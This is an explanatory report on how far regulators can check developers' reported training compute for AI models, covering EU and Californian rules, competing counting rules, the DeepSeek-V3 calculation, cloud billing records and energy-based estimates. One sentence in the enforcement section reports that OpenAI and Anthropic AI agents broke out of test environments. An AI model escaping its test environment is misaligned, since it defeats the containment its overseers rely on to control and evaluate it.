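# How Far Verifying Reported Training Compute Can Verify What AI Training Achieved

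## What a training compute report says and who asks for it

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Governments have begun to use it to decide which models need closer oversight. In the European Union, a developer whose model passes a set threshold must notify the authorities and take on extra safety duties. The threshold in California's law on the most advanced models is ten times higher. Developers supply the figure themselves, so somebody has to check it. Even an exact figure measures only the arithmetic used in training, and regulators mostly want to know what the finished model can do.

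### Training, FLOP and chip-hours

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn input text into output text. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the training program gives the model a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The program compares this prediction with the actual next word, then adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. For the largest models, it repeats this across trillions of words. A model that predicts text well after this training has also learned a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning.

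Post-training is everything developers do to the weights after pre-training. They may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to typical questions. They may also use reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A compute report has to cover both stages because European and Californian rules both count post-training towards the total.

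The computation in AI training consists of additions and multiplications. One such step on numbers in floating-point format, the usual way for a computer to store numbers with a fractional part, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP measure the amount of computation done, while FLOP per second measure a chip's speed. A chip-hour is one AI chip running, or reserved, for one hour. It is commonly called a "GPU-hour" because most AI chips are graphics processing units. Cloud companies bill in chip-hours, so the first records of a training run are often in that unit.

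To get from chip-hours to FLOP, one needs to know how fast the chips can go and how much of that speed the training run really used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H the peak speed of each chip, and U the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. Utilisation stays well below 100% in practice because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

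Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, for a total of 21.6 million chip-hours. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and utilisation averages 40%, one chip-hour yields 3,600 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP, and the whole run comes to about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. At 30% utilisation, the same run would yield only 2.3 × 10^25. Someone can therefore establish the chip-hours from an invoice, but their FLOP estimate could be off by a quarter or more unless they also inspect the developer's software.

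### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that supplies a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. It puts the heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, security or society that come with the most advanced capabilities. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, presumes that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

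*Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate training compute before the large pretraining run begins, since companies book their chips well in advance. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold should keep tracking the running total throughout the model's development.

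The notification can be brief, but it must state the amount in FLOP to two significant figures and describe how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. Under the guidelines, the provider may use any estimation method that, in its best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. The developer in the example above would write "3.1 × 10^25 FLOP", and the true value could lie anywhere between about 2.2 and 4.0 × 10^25 without a breach. Detailed rules, for instance on synthetic data and merged models, determine what counts toward the total.

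Article 53 and Annex XI of the Act also require the provider to keep a fuller record, technical documentation that covers the computing used in training, the training time and the energy consumed. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers must keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, on request. This documentation is more useful to an auditor than the notification, which gives only the FLOP total, because the auditor can check that total against the training time and energy.

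California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. With the chips of the earlier example, 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours, so that developer would have to notify the EU but would fall below California's threshold.

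The Californian law uses compute differently from the European one. A developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, covering its release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use, among other things. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The report does not have to include a compute figure. The developer determines for itself whether it has passed 10^26, and the statute does not require it to disclose by how much, or to show the calculation if it concludes that it has not. Each year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether parties other than the developer could verify who falls under them.

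### Who can check the figure

The European Commission has been able to enforce the European duties only since 2 August 2026. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that the Commission can demand information, request access to a model for evaluation, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative.

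An implementing regulation of 20 July 2026, summarised in *European legal update* (Patašiūtė, Prakapavičius and Tihomirova, 2026), sets the procedure for evaluations. It covers the appointment of independent experts and access to models through source code and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software send queries to a model. API access does little to help check a compute figure, because an examiner can observe the finished model at work but learns almost nothing about how many chips ran for how long. Source code might reveal more, if the Commission obtains the code of the training program.

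The Commission's more useful power is to request documents. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission states its legal basis and purpose, specifies what it wants and sets a deadline, and that an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer can expose the provider to the full range of fines. This gives the provider a reason to be honest, but only in proportion to the chance that somebody would notice a false number. Mondaq also describes a power to inspect premises and interview staff, but ties it to AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence, such as a chatbot from the same company that built the underlying model. It lists no such power for checking duties that apply to the model itself.

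The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on the 29th according to Mondaq and on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq reports that one set covered safety, security and outside evaluation, and that another asked more than 30 companies about copyright and their summaries of training data. Further requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after their AI agents had broken out of test environments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that formal proceedings might follow within weeks. None of these accounts mentions a check on any company's reported compute. Staffing may partly explain this, since *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people.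 The Commission also prefers to begin with informal compliance dialogues and keeps its formal powers for when those fail.

California has weaker powers. Under SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which apply to the large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. The statute creates no power to audit training records or data centres. *Trust but Verify*, a report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes the law as one that trusts companies to disclose their practices and empowers government bodies to verify the claims. That may be true of claims about risk management, but the statute does not set out how to verify claims about compute. The report adds that New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks, so the gap could extend beyond California.

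In both jurisdictions, then, the figure that decides whether the rules apply still comes from the company to which they would apply.

### Why regulators chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, makes the fullest case for basing a law on compute. Its strongest argument is about timing. A developer must plan and pay for a large run before starting it, and so can estimate its compute before the model exists. Capability tests need a model to test, so a regulator who waits for their results learns about a dangerous model only after somebody has built it.

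Outsiders can also check compute, at least in principle. Chips, electricity and cloud contracts leave traces with third parties, and an inspector can examine these without seeing the training data or the model's design. But Erben and colleagues judge that the feasibility of comprehensive verification is probably limited in practice without new legal frameworks or international agreements. They also find it unclear whether the AI Act authorizes the Commission to obtain cloud providers' data.

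Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold applies to companies that can afford to comply and exempts university groups and small firms. The Commission's guidelines add that compute is practical to use because it combines the size of the model and the amount of training data into a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

Reports of training compute are useful only if compute is related to what models can do. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models showing that larger training runs tended to have lower pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. They also argue that this link is hard to game, because under current methods a developer that uses less compute gets a less capable model. But they report that compute does not reliably predict performance on individual tasks, and that its correlation with general capability has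 weakened as developers find other ways to improve their models. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable approach for now.

The Act reflects that doubt. Its threshold creates a presumption that a provider may try to rebut with benchmark results or other evidence that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, though the provider bears the burden of proof. The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact warrant it. The level of the threshold is disputed too. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to any update.

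### Three separate questions

Someone who receives a compute report can ask whether the number is right, whether it is complete, and what they can infer from it about the model. People tend to treat these as the same question, but evidence that answers one may not help answer the others.

An auditor can check the figure for a declared run by recomputing it from chips, time and utilisation and comparing the result with bills, logs and power use. The report may still be incomplete. A developer can report one run exactly and omit a second that would have put the model over the threshold, or leave out a whole model. Erben and colleagues treat completeness as a separate verification problem. It is harder than checking accuracy because the auditor has to search for chips and runs that appear in none of the documents on file. How much can be inferred about the model from the figure depends on how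 well compute predicts capability, and auditing cannot change that relationship.

Two companies can correctly report the same training compute and produce models with very different capabilities. In a hypothetical case, Alder and Birch each notify the Commission of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors confirm both figures from cloud bills and training logs, and are satisfied that neither company trained anything else. Alder trained on a carelessly filtered copy of the web, using methods several years old. Birch used better data and a more efficient method, and spent part of its compute on reinforcement learning on software security tasks. Alder's model can draft serviceable letters, while Birch's can find and exploit flaws in programs that professional testers had passed as safe.

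## Recomputing a declared figure

To recompute a declared figure, a verifier has to know which computing counts toward it. Developing a large model takes far more than the one long run that produces its weights. Engineers also train small versions to test ideas, abandon runs that go wrong, use other models to write training text, and have the model attempt huge numbers of tasks during reinforcement learning. People who count these items differently can honestly reach totals several times apart for the same model.

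### What counts towards the total

The European Commission (2025) set out the EU's working rules for counting training compute in an annex to its guidelines. The rules are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under these rules, developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and in particular all compute that directly contributed to changes in its weights. Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule that would count a doubtful item only if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

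The large developers have their own version, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in response, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, that the Forum's exclusions would open loopholes. They want developers to count all the compute they use on a project, whether or not it contributed to the final weights.

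Failed runs and experiments show the difference most plainly. The European Commission does not count computing that helped only through what people learned from it. This exclusion covers exploratory research and, on a natural reading, runs that the developer abandons and discards. If engineers restart from an abandoned run's saved weights, however, the computing that produced those weights counts. Erben and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum also exclude discarded branches. Erben and colleagues do so because they see these branches as adding to general knowledge in the field, much as earlier published work does. Casper and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train several models with different setups and keep the best. A company that trains five full-size models this way has used the computing of all five to get one, and it is hard to see why it should declare only one run.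 The Commission's annex does not mention this case, but its reasoning about synthetic data suggests counting all five.

Synthetic data is training material that a model has written. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the European Commission wants the compute for all 100 counted, because the developer needed all 100 to find the 10. It exempts synthetic data that anyone can access, because that data may be indistinguishable from other public data. This gives a developer near the threshold a reason to post its synthetic data online. Casper and colleagues propose a similar exemption for free resources, but they apply it to other people's resources and suggest that regulators still count whatever the same developer released in, say, the previous six months. Erben and colleagues would exclude any synthetic data that could equally well train another model. They concede that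 recital 111 of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, so a developer in the EU could hardly rely on their recommendation.

A developer that buys synthetic text from another company cannot see how much computing went into the text. Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate based on the market price of computing.

In distillation, a student model learns from material produced by a teacher model. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute used to run it to write examples, as synthetic data generation. Erben and colleagues also exclude the teacher's training, and count running the teacher only where its output is tied to the student's training, for instance where it supplies a probability for every possible next word. They argue that nobody can work out how much of the teacher's training compute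 contributes to the student's capability. Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training in full, because developers could otherwise shift most of a project into the exempt part. Both arguments have merit. A full count would put a small, weak student over the threshold merely because it had a large teacher, and Casper and colleagues do not explain how to divide one teacher's compute among several students.

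The gap in the rules matters most for reinforcement learning. The model has to generate each attempt before it can be rewarded, and generating attempts can take much more compute than the weight updates that follow. Erben and colleagues give the extreme example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Choosing a move in self-play took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, over 500 times the roughly 10^11 FLOP needed to train on that move. They count the self-play compute because the moves depended on the program's state at the time. The European Commission's annex does not mention reinforcement learning attempts. Its closest rule, on synthetic data, would include failed attempts as well as successful ones, but a developer could argue otherwise.

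The table below applies the four sets of rules to one hypothetical model. Its developer distilled it from a larger in-house teacher and kept the synthetic data private. "No rule" means the Forum's brief does not address the item.

| Item | FLOP (× 10^24) | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pretraining run | 7.2 | counts | counts | counts | counts |
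| Work repeated to save memory | 2.4 | left out | left out | counts | left out |
| Abandoned pretraining run | 2.0 | left out | left out | counts | left out |
| Small test versions | 1.0 | left out | left out | counts | left out |
| Running the teacher to write data | 1.5 | counts | left out | counts | no rule |
| Training the teacher | 12.0 | left out | left out | counts | no rule |
| Reinforcement learning attempts | 2.0 | counts, by analogy | counts | counts | no rule |
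| Weight updates in reinforcement learning | 0.5 | counts | counts | counts | counts |
| **Total** | | **11.2** | **9.7** | **28.6** | **7.7 to 23.2** |

The developer has to notify the Commission because 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP is over the European threshold. Publishing the synthetic data would not change the model, but it would lower the total to 9.7 × 10^24, and the presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply. Omitting reinforcement learning attempts, on the grounds that the annex does not mention them, would also leave the model unchanged and would give a total of 9.2 × 10^24.

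Allowances for small items can have the same effect. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would let developers leave out techniques that together take less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for them. They argue that thresholds are set a factor of ten apart, so an omission of that size is negligible. That is reasonable for a model at 5 × 10^25, which would stay above a 10^25 threshold, but a developer at 1.2 × 10^25 that left out 19% would report 9.7 × 10^24 and fall below it.

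A declared figure also depends on what counts as one model. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining and then makes two variants, a coding model and a chat model, with another 8 × 10^23 each. The European Commission counts everything the same provider builds on one large pretraining run as a single model, for a total of 1.06 × 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum counts each variant separately, at 9.8 × 10^24. Where several variants exceed a threshold, it would have the developer report only the best one in each period of, for example, six months. If a different company modifies the model, the European Commission treats that company as a provider in its own right only when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

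Building a model out of existing ones can produce a still larger gap. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that uses ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, as separate parts of one larger model. They would count only the largest part, which gives 10^25 FLOP, although they acknowledge that a developer might exploit this to hide computing. The European Commission counts the training behind all the weights in the new model, which gives 10^26 FLOP. The two rules are closer when a developer merges models by blending their weights into a single set. In that case, Erben and colleagues also add up the computing, and they count only once any starting model that the merged models share.

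An auditor can deal with most of these disagreements by asking for a breakdown. Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports that justify each estimate and exemption, as in financial accounting. Anyone who has the table's second column can work out the total under whichever rule applies, which is impossible from a single figure in FLOP.

### Two formulas

A developer can estimate the FLOP in two ways for each training stage that counts. The hardware estimate uses the Commission's formula, C = N × L × H × U, which multiplies the number of chips (N) by their running time in seconds (L), peak speed (H) and utilisation (U). If the number of chips changes during a run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

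H depends on the number format. Chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Fewer bits give less precision, but each halving typically doubles the speed, according to Erben and colleagues. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation as one FLOP whatever its precision, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can perform up to twice as many FLOP in the same chip-hours.

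The parameter estimate starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, also called weights. D is the number of tokens the model is trained on. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. If the model is trained on the same text twice, the tokens in that text count twice.

The 6 is the number of operations that training takes per weight per token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the chip multiplies an incoming value by the weight and adds the product to a running sum, for two operations. In the backward pass, the program works out how each part of the model contributed to the error. Each weight requires two such multiply-and-add steps, one to carry the error signal back to the preceding layer and one to determine how the weight should change, for four more operations. When developers freeze some of the weights, the program can skip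 the second of these steps for them, and Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen weight.

The formula leaves out some work, chiefly attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the others in the text. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. Erben and colleagues compared the formula with a detailed calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed calculation 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Only about 5% of that training used texts of 131,000 tokens, and the error would be larger for a model trained mainly on texts that long. The European Commission's condition for using the formula is that the number of parameters be well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. For a 131,000-token input, a twelfth is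 about 11,000, and the models at issue have billions of parameters, so they would meet the condition even when the error is larger.

For a mixture-of-experts model, P should count only the active parameters, those used to process a given token. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

The hardware estimate uses chip numbers and running times, which an auditor may be able to check with a cloud company, whereas the parameter estimate uses parameter and token counts, which developers may regard as trade secrets. However, an auditor can apply the parameter estimate to each stage separately, which isn't possible with the hardware estimate when chips do several jobs at once. The European Commission lets providers choose either method, but Erben and colleagues want them to report both and compare the average with the threshold.

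### The DeepSeek-V3 calculation

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published enough about its V3 model for outsiders to try both formulas. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek's 2024 technical report gives 14.8 trillion tokens for pretraining and 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 chip made for the Chinese market. The parameter estimate is:

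6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about a third of the European threshold. An auditor who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6.0 × 10^25, eighteen times as much, and would conclude that DeepSeek's model was far above it.

The hardware estimate starts from 2.66 million chip-hours, or 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds. An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at full speed the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The three published inputs do not include utilisation, but if the chips performed 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP out of that possible 9.5 × 10^24, utilisation was about 35%. DeepSeek ran most of the heavy arithmetic in 8-bit format, which has twice the peak speed, and the same work measured against that peak gives a utilisation of about 17%.

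Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models. The 16-bit figure falls well inside it and the 8-bit figure slightly below, as expected for a run that mixed formats. They also cite 2,048 chips for DeepSeek's cluster and consider two to four months usual for leading models. Spread over that many chips, the hours come to 54 days, which is a little under that range but still plausible.

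This check shows that the reported hours, tokens and parameters are consistent with each other. It doesn't prove that 3.3 × 10^24 is right, because the 35% was itself calculated from the parameter estimate. If DeepSeek had reported a tenth of the hours, utilisation measured against 16-bit peak speed would have been about 350%, and an auditor would have known that at least one of the inputs was false.

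The reported hours also limit how much compute pretraining could have used. Even at 100% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 2.66 million H800 hours yield less than the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In 8-bit arithmetic they could exceed it, but only if utilisation was above about 53%. An auditor who trusts the hours can therefore be fairly confident, without knowing anything about the model's design, that pretraining stayed below the threshold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar calculation for treaty verification, in which data centres account for their chips' activities and then show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run.

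After pretraining, V3 took another 119,000 chip-hours for training on longer texts and 5,000 for post-training, according to DeepSeek's technical report. This brings the total to 2.79 million chip-hours, which the report prices at about $5.6 million. The report states that this excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Casper and colleagues call the total misleadingly low because it also leaves out the cost of training R1, a DeepSeek reasoning model from which V3 partly learned.

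Whether DeepSeek's declared figure is too low depends on the counting rule. Under the European Commission's rules, DeepSeek could leave out both the experiments and R1's training, but it would have to add the compute R1 used to write examples for V3, unless it had made those examples public. The $5.6 million figure may be a fair statement of the final run's cost, but it doesn't show how much another company would have to spend to develop V3 from scratch.

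### Why honest estimates differ

Erben and colleagues compared both estimates for 23 models whose developers had disclosed the necessary details. On average, the two differed by a factor of 1.4, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier work that found the methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of 2, even when some inputs are guesses. These differences are large compared with the 30% margin in the Commission's guidelines. A provider acting in good faith and keeping careful records may declare 10^25 FLOP using one method, and an auditor using the other may well get 1.4 × 10^25, which is outside the margin.

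Much of the difference comes from utilisation, which outsiders usually have to guess. The European Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. Applied to DeepSeek's chip-hours, that assumption gives 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP at the 16-bit peak speed and 9.5 × 10^24 at the 8-bit peak speed, just short of the threshold. The parameter estimate was 3.3 × 10^24. Someone could therefore start from correct chip-hours, make no arithmetical error and still overestimate the total almost threefold.

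The same thing may have happened in the Commission's annex. One of its examples, Model H, has a billion parameters and took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates that training used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The annex does not give the number of tokens, but under the parameter formula a billion-parameter model would need about 108 trillion to use that much compute. The largest token count anywhere else in the annex is 36 trillion. If Model H was trained on no more than that, its utilisation was at most about 16% and the Commission's estimate is at least three times too high.

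Developers can avoid the guesswork because they measure utilisation during the run. The usual measure, model FLOP utilisation, which Erben and colleagues recommend, is the number of tokens the system processes per second, multiplied by the FLOP that the model's design requires per token and divided by the chips' peak speed. Putting that value into the hardware formula just reproduces the parameter estimate, so the two figures agree because they are the same calculation. An auditor should therefore ask how the developer obtained U before relying on a close match. Chip-monitoring software often uses "utilisation" for a different quantity, the share of time in which a chip is doing anything at all, which can be close to 100% while the chip runs at a third of its peak speed.

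Chips also repeat work. The backward pass needs the forward pass's intermediate results (activations), which for a large model can take up more memory than the chips have. Developers often have the program discard them and recalculate them when needed. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the number of operations per weight and token rises from six to eight, and the chips perform 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP for a run whose formula gives 10^25. To reach 1.5 × 10^25, the program would have to repeat one and a half forward passes for each token, so an overhead of that size needs some further explanation.

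The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude these repeated operations because they save memory without making the model more capable. Casper and colleagues would rather count every operation the chips carry out. Under the Commission's rule, a counter on the chips can show a third more operations than an honest developer declares. A developer that has under-reported by a quarter could therefore attribute the gap to repeated operations. The settings of the training program would show whether it repeated the forward pass, and for which parts of the model.

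Even frequent hardware failures can have little effect on utilisation. A chip failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, and Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that these failures lowered utilisation by about 1%.

### Agreement between estimates as a test

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators check the two estimates against each other. If the estimates differed significantly, the regulator would examine the inputs more closely. If they differed by more than a factor of ten, or did not match other information from the developer, the regulator could treat this as evidence of non-compliance.

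A tenfold limit leaves a lot of room for under-reporting. Suppose an auditor has a sound parameter estimate and the developer understates only its hardware figure. If honest estimates would have agreed exactly, the developer could declare a run of 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP as 9.9 × 10^24 without exceeding the limit. That would move the run from just below the Californian threshold to just below the European one. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2, so the developer could under-report nearly twentyfold if the parameter estimate is half the true hardware figure, but only about fivefold if it is double.

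Averaging the two figures does not fix this. In the main text, Erben and colleagues recommend the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two estimates. Suppose a developer with a true total of 3.1 × 10^25 reports this honestly as its hardware estimate but falsely gives 3.1 × 10^24 as its parameter estimate. The estimates differ by a factor of exactly ten, which is within the limit, and their geometric mean is 9.8 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. In the annex, Erben and colleagues instead recommend the harmonic mean, which lies closer to the smaller number and here gives 5.6 × 10^24. The choice of mean hardly matters for honest estimates that differ by a factor of 1.4, but the harmonic mean makes it easier to cheat by falsifying one of the estimates.

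The study's data would support a much lower limit. The average gap is 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a gap of three is more than two standard deviations above the average. The sample is small and includes only developers that chose to publish their details, so it may understate how far apart honest figures can be. The example of Model H also suggests that a bad guess about utilisation can produce a threefold gap without any dishonesty. A gap of three therefore seems enough to justify demanding the inputs, but not imposing a fine. Even this stricter limit would let a developer that used 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP declare 9.9 × 10^24 if the auditor checked nothing else.

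No limit helps if the developer falsifies both estimates in the same proportion. In the earlier example, the developer ran 10,000 chips for 90 days and used 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It could declare 26 days and understate the number of training tokens to match. Both formulas would then give about 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and utilisation would still be a believable 40%. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a provider's own disclosures does not detect fraudulent reporting. To catch this developer, the auditor needs at least one input from someone else, such as a cloud company's bill for the missing 64 days or a record of the data centre's power use.

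## Checking a declared run against cloud records and power use

AI companies often rent their chips, so an auditor can start with the cloud company's records. The other outside check is how much electricity the chips use.

### What cloud companies record

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how cloud companies could help enforce AI rules, describes which records these companies keep. It draws on privacy policies and on interviews with large and small providers.

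| Record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | type of chip, number of machines, hours | yes | hardly |
| Cluster | power use, traffic between machines | yes | to some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine | chip and memory activity | some do | to some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Program | code, data, training settings | no, by design | not applicable |

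Billing records are the best place to start because customers can hardly alter them. The developer in the earlier example ran its chips for 90 days and declared 26. Its cloud company would have billed it for 21.6 million chip-hours, while the declaration accounts for only 6.2 million. That gap doesn't prove the declaration false, because the developer might say that during the other 64 days the chips ran finished models for customers, tested ideas or stood idle. Under the European Commission's rules, none of that would count towards the model's training compute.

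Multiplying chips by hours therefore gives only a loose upper bound on the compute used in any one run. At full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 21.6 million hours on these chips come to 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range that Erben and colleagues give, they come to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 9.3 × 10^25 in 8-bit. From the bill alone, an auditor could conclude that the developer was probably below the Californian threshold, but could not tell whether it was above or below the European one.

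Some providers can measure utilisation instead of guessing it. Chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have executed, and a provider can also see how fast data moves in and out of their memory. The total still covers everything the customer ran, so it is only an upper bound on the compute used in the declared run.

An auditor can look at the network to help divide the total among different jobs. Machines without a fast connection between them are poorly suited to working on the same large run. If the provider's plans showed the 10,000 chips as ten separate groups of 1,000, the auditor could largely rule out a single run on all of them.

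Traffic also differs between training and serving customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes the expected pattern for large-scale training as fairly constant chip use, regular exchanges between machines, and little communication with the internet. A company serving customers would receive outside requests all day. If the developer's traffic in the 64 days looked like training, its explanation would be hard to believe. But these patterns depend on how companies train their models, so providers would have to keep their descriptions up to date.

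### Providers that are not independent, or not local

A cloud bill is good evidence partly because the provider wants payment for every hour and the customer doesn't want to pay for hours it never used. Google builds data centres for its own AI products, so an auditor checking a run there may find only internal records. Close partnerships weaken the evidence too. In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* pointed to the ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic, and warned of unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, since both partners profit from rapid progress. It recommends extra outside scrutiny and a whistleblower scheme in such cases. An auditor could also turn to companies with no stake in the model, such as the electricity supplier.

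If the data centre is abroad, a regulator may be unable to obtain its records, even if they are genuine. The United States passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 because its authorities had struggled to obtain data that American companies stored in other countries. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sharing data with the United States, on privacy grounds. A company's bill for chips contains little personal data, so privacy law may be less of an obstacle, but a foreign provider could still refuse to answer a European regulator. The regulator could ask the developer for its copy of the bill, but would then be relying on the developer again.

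*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that allies could have providers report to the customer's home government, and that governments could exchange some information. Rival states would find this harder to accept, because each would suspect the other of using the records for espionage.

### Turning energy into FLOP

Every operation a chip performs uses some energy, so an auditor who knows the energy can try to work back to the number of operations. The simplest version is:

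C ≈ (E − P₀ × t) / e

E is the energy the chips used, in joules. P₀ is the power they draw without doing useful work, t is the running time in seconds, and e is the energy per FLOP. The auditor measures P₀ on idle chips, then finds e by running training programs whose FLOP counts are known.

Suppose a chip draws 50 watts when idle, and a known job of 2 × 10^16 FLOP uses 100,000 joules above idle, or 5 joules per trillion FLOP. If the chip later runs an unknown job at 300 watts for an hour, it uses 250 × 3,600, or 900,000, joules above idle, which suggests the job took 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP.

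A researcher tested this approach in 2026 on two Nvidia V100s, data-centre chips several generations old. Each chip held a full copy of a small language model and trained it on randomly generated tokens. After every step, the two chips averaged their results. The researcher tried 91 configurations, which differed in the width and depth of the model, the length of the texts and other settings, and kept the 88 in which the chips were busy at least 80% of the time. Each configuration ran ten times. A software library calculated the true FLOP from the sizes of the matrices the program multiplied.

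The estimator first used three signals: the chips' power draw, how often their memory was active, and the traffic on the link between them. In each of 200 rounds, the researcher calibrated it on a random two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest. The median error was 15.1%. Leaving out the link traffic made no difference, and using power draw alone lowered the error to 12.9%. This helps auditors, because a power meter would be much easier to fit than a tap on the connections between chips. A small neural network using all three signals and the running time had an error of 10.4%, slightly above the researcher's target of 10%.

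Workloads designed to mislead the estimator raised its median error to about 25%, and in the worst case its estimate was 41% too low. One person acted as both attacker and defender, so a separate team of attackers might cause larger errors.

An estimate with an error of that size could still expose a large lie. If a power reading understated the 90-day run by 41%, the estimate would be 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, still twice the 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP that the developer declared. The estimate would be much less useful near a threshold, where a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP could be estimated at 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

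### From two chips to a cluster

The same researcher had earlier tried the method on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer that draws at most 25 watts. The mean error was 4.5% across 21 configurations, although in 59% of the random splits the estimate for at least one configuration was off by more than 10%. The two studies are not strictly comparable, since one gives a mean and the other a median, and the V100 configurations were more varied. Still, a similar estimator had about three times the error on two data-centre chips as on the Jetson's single small chip, and the largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips.

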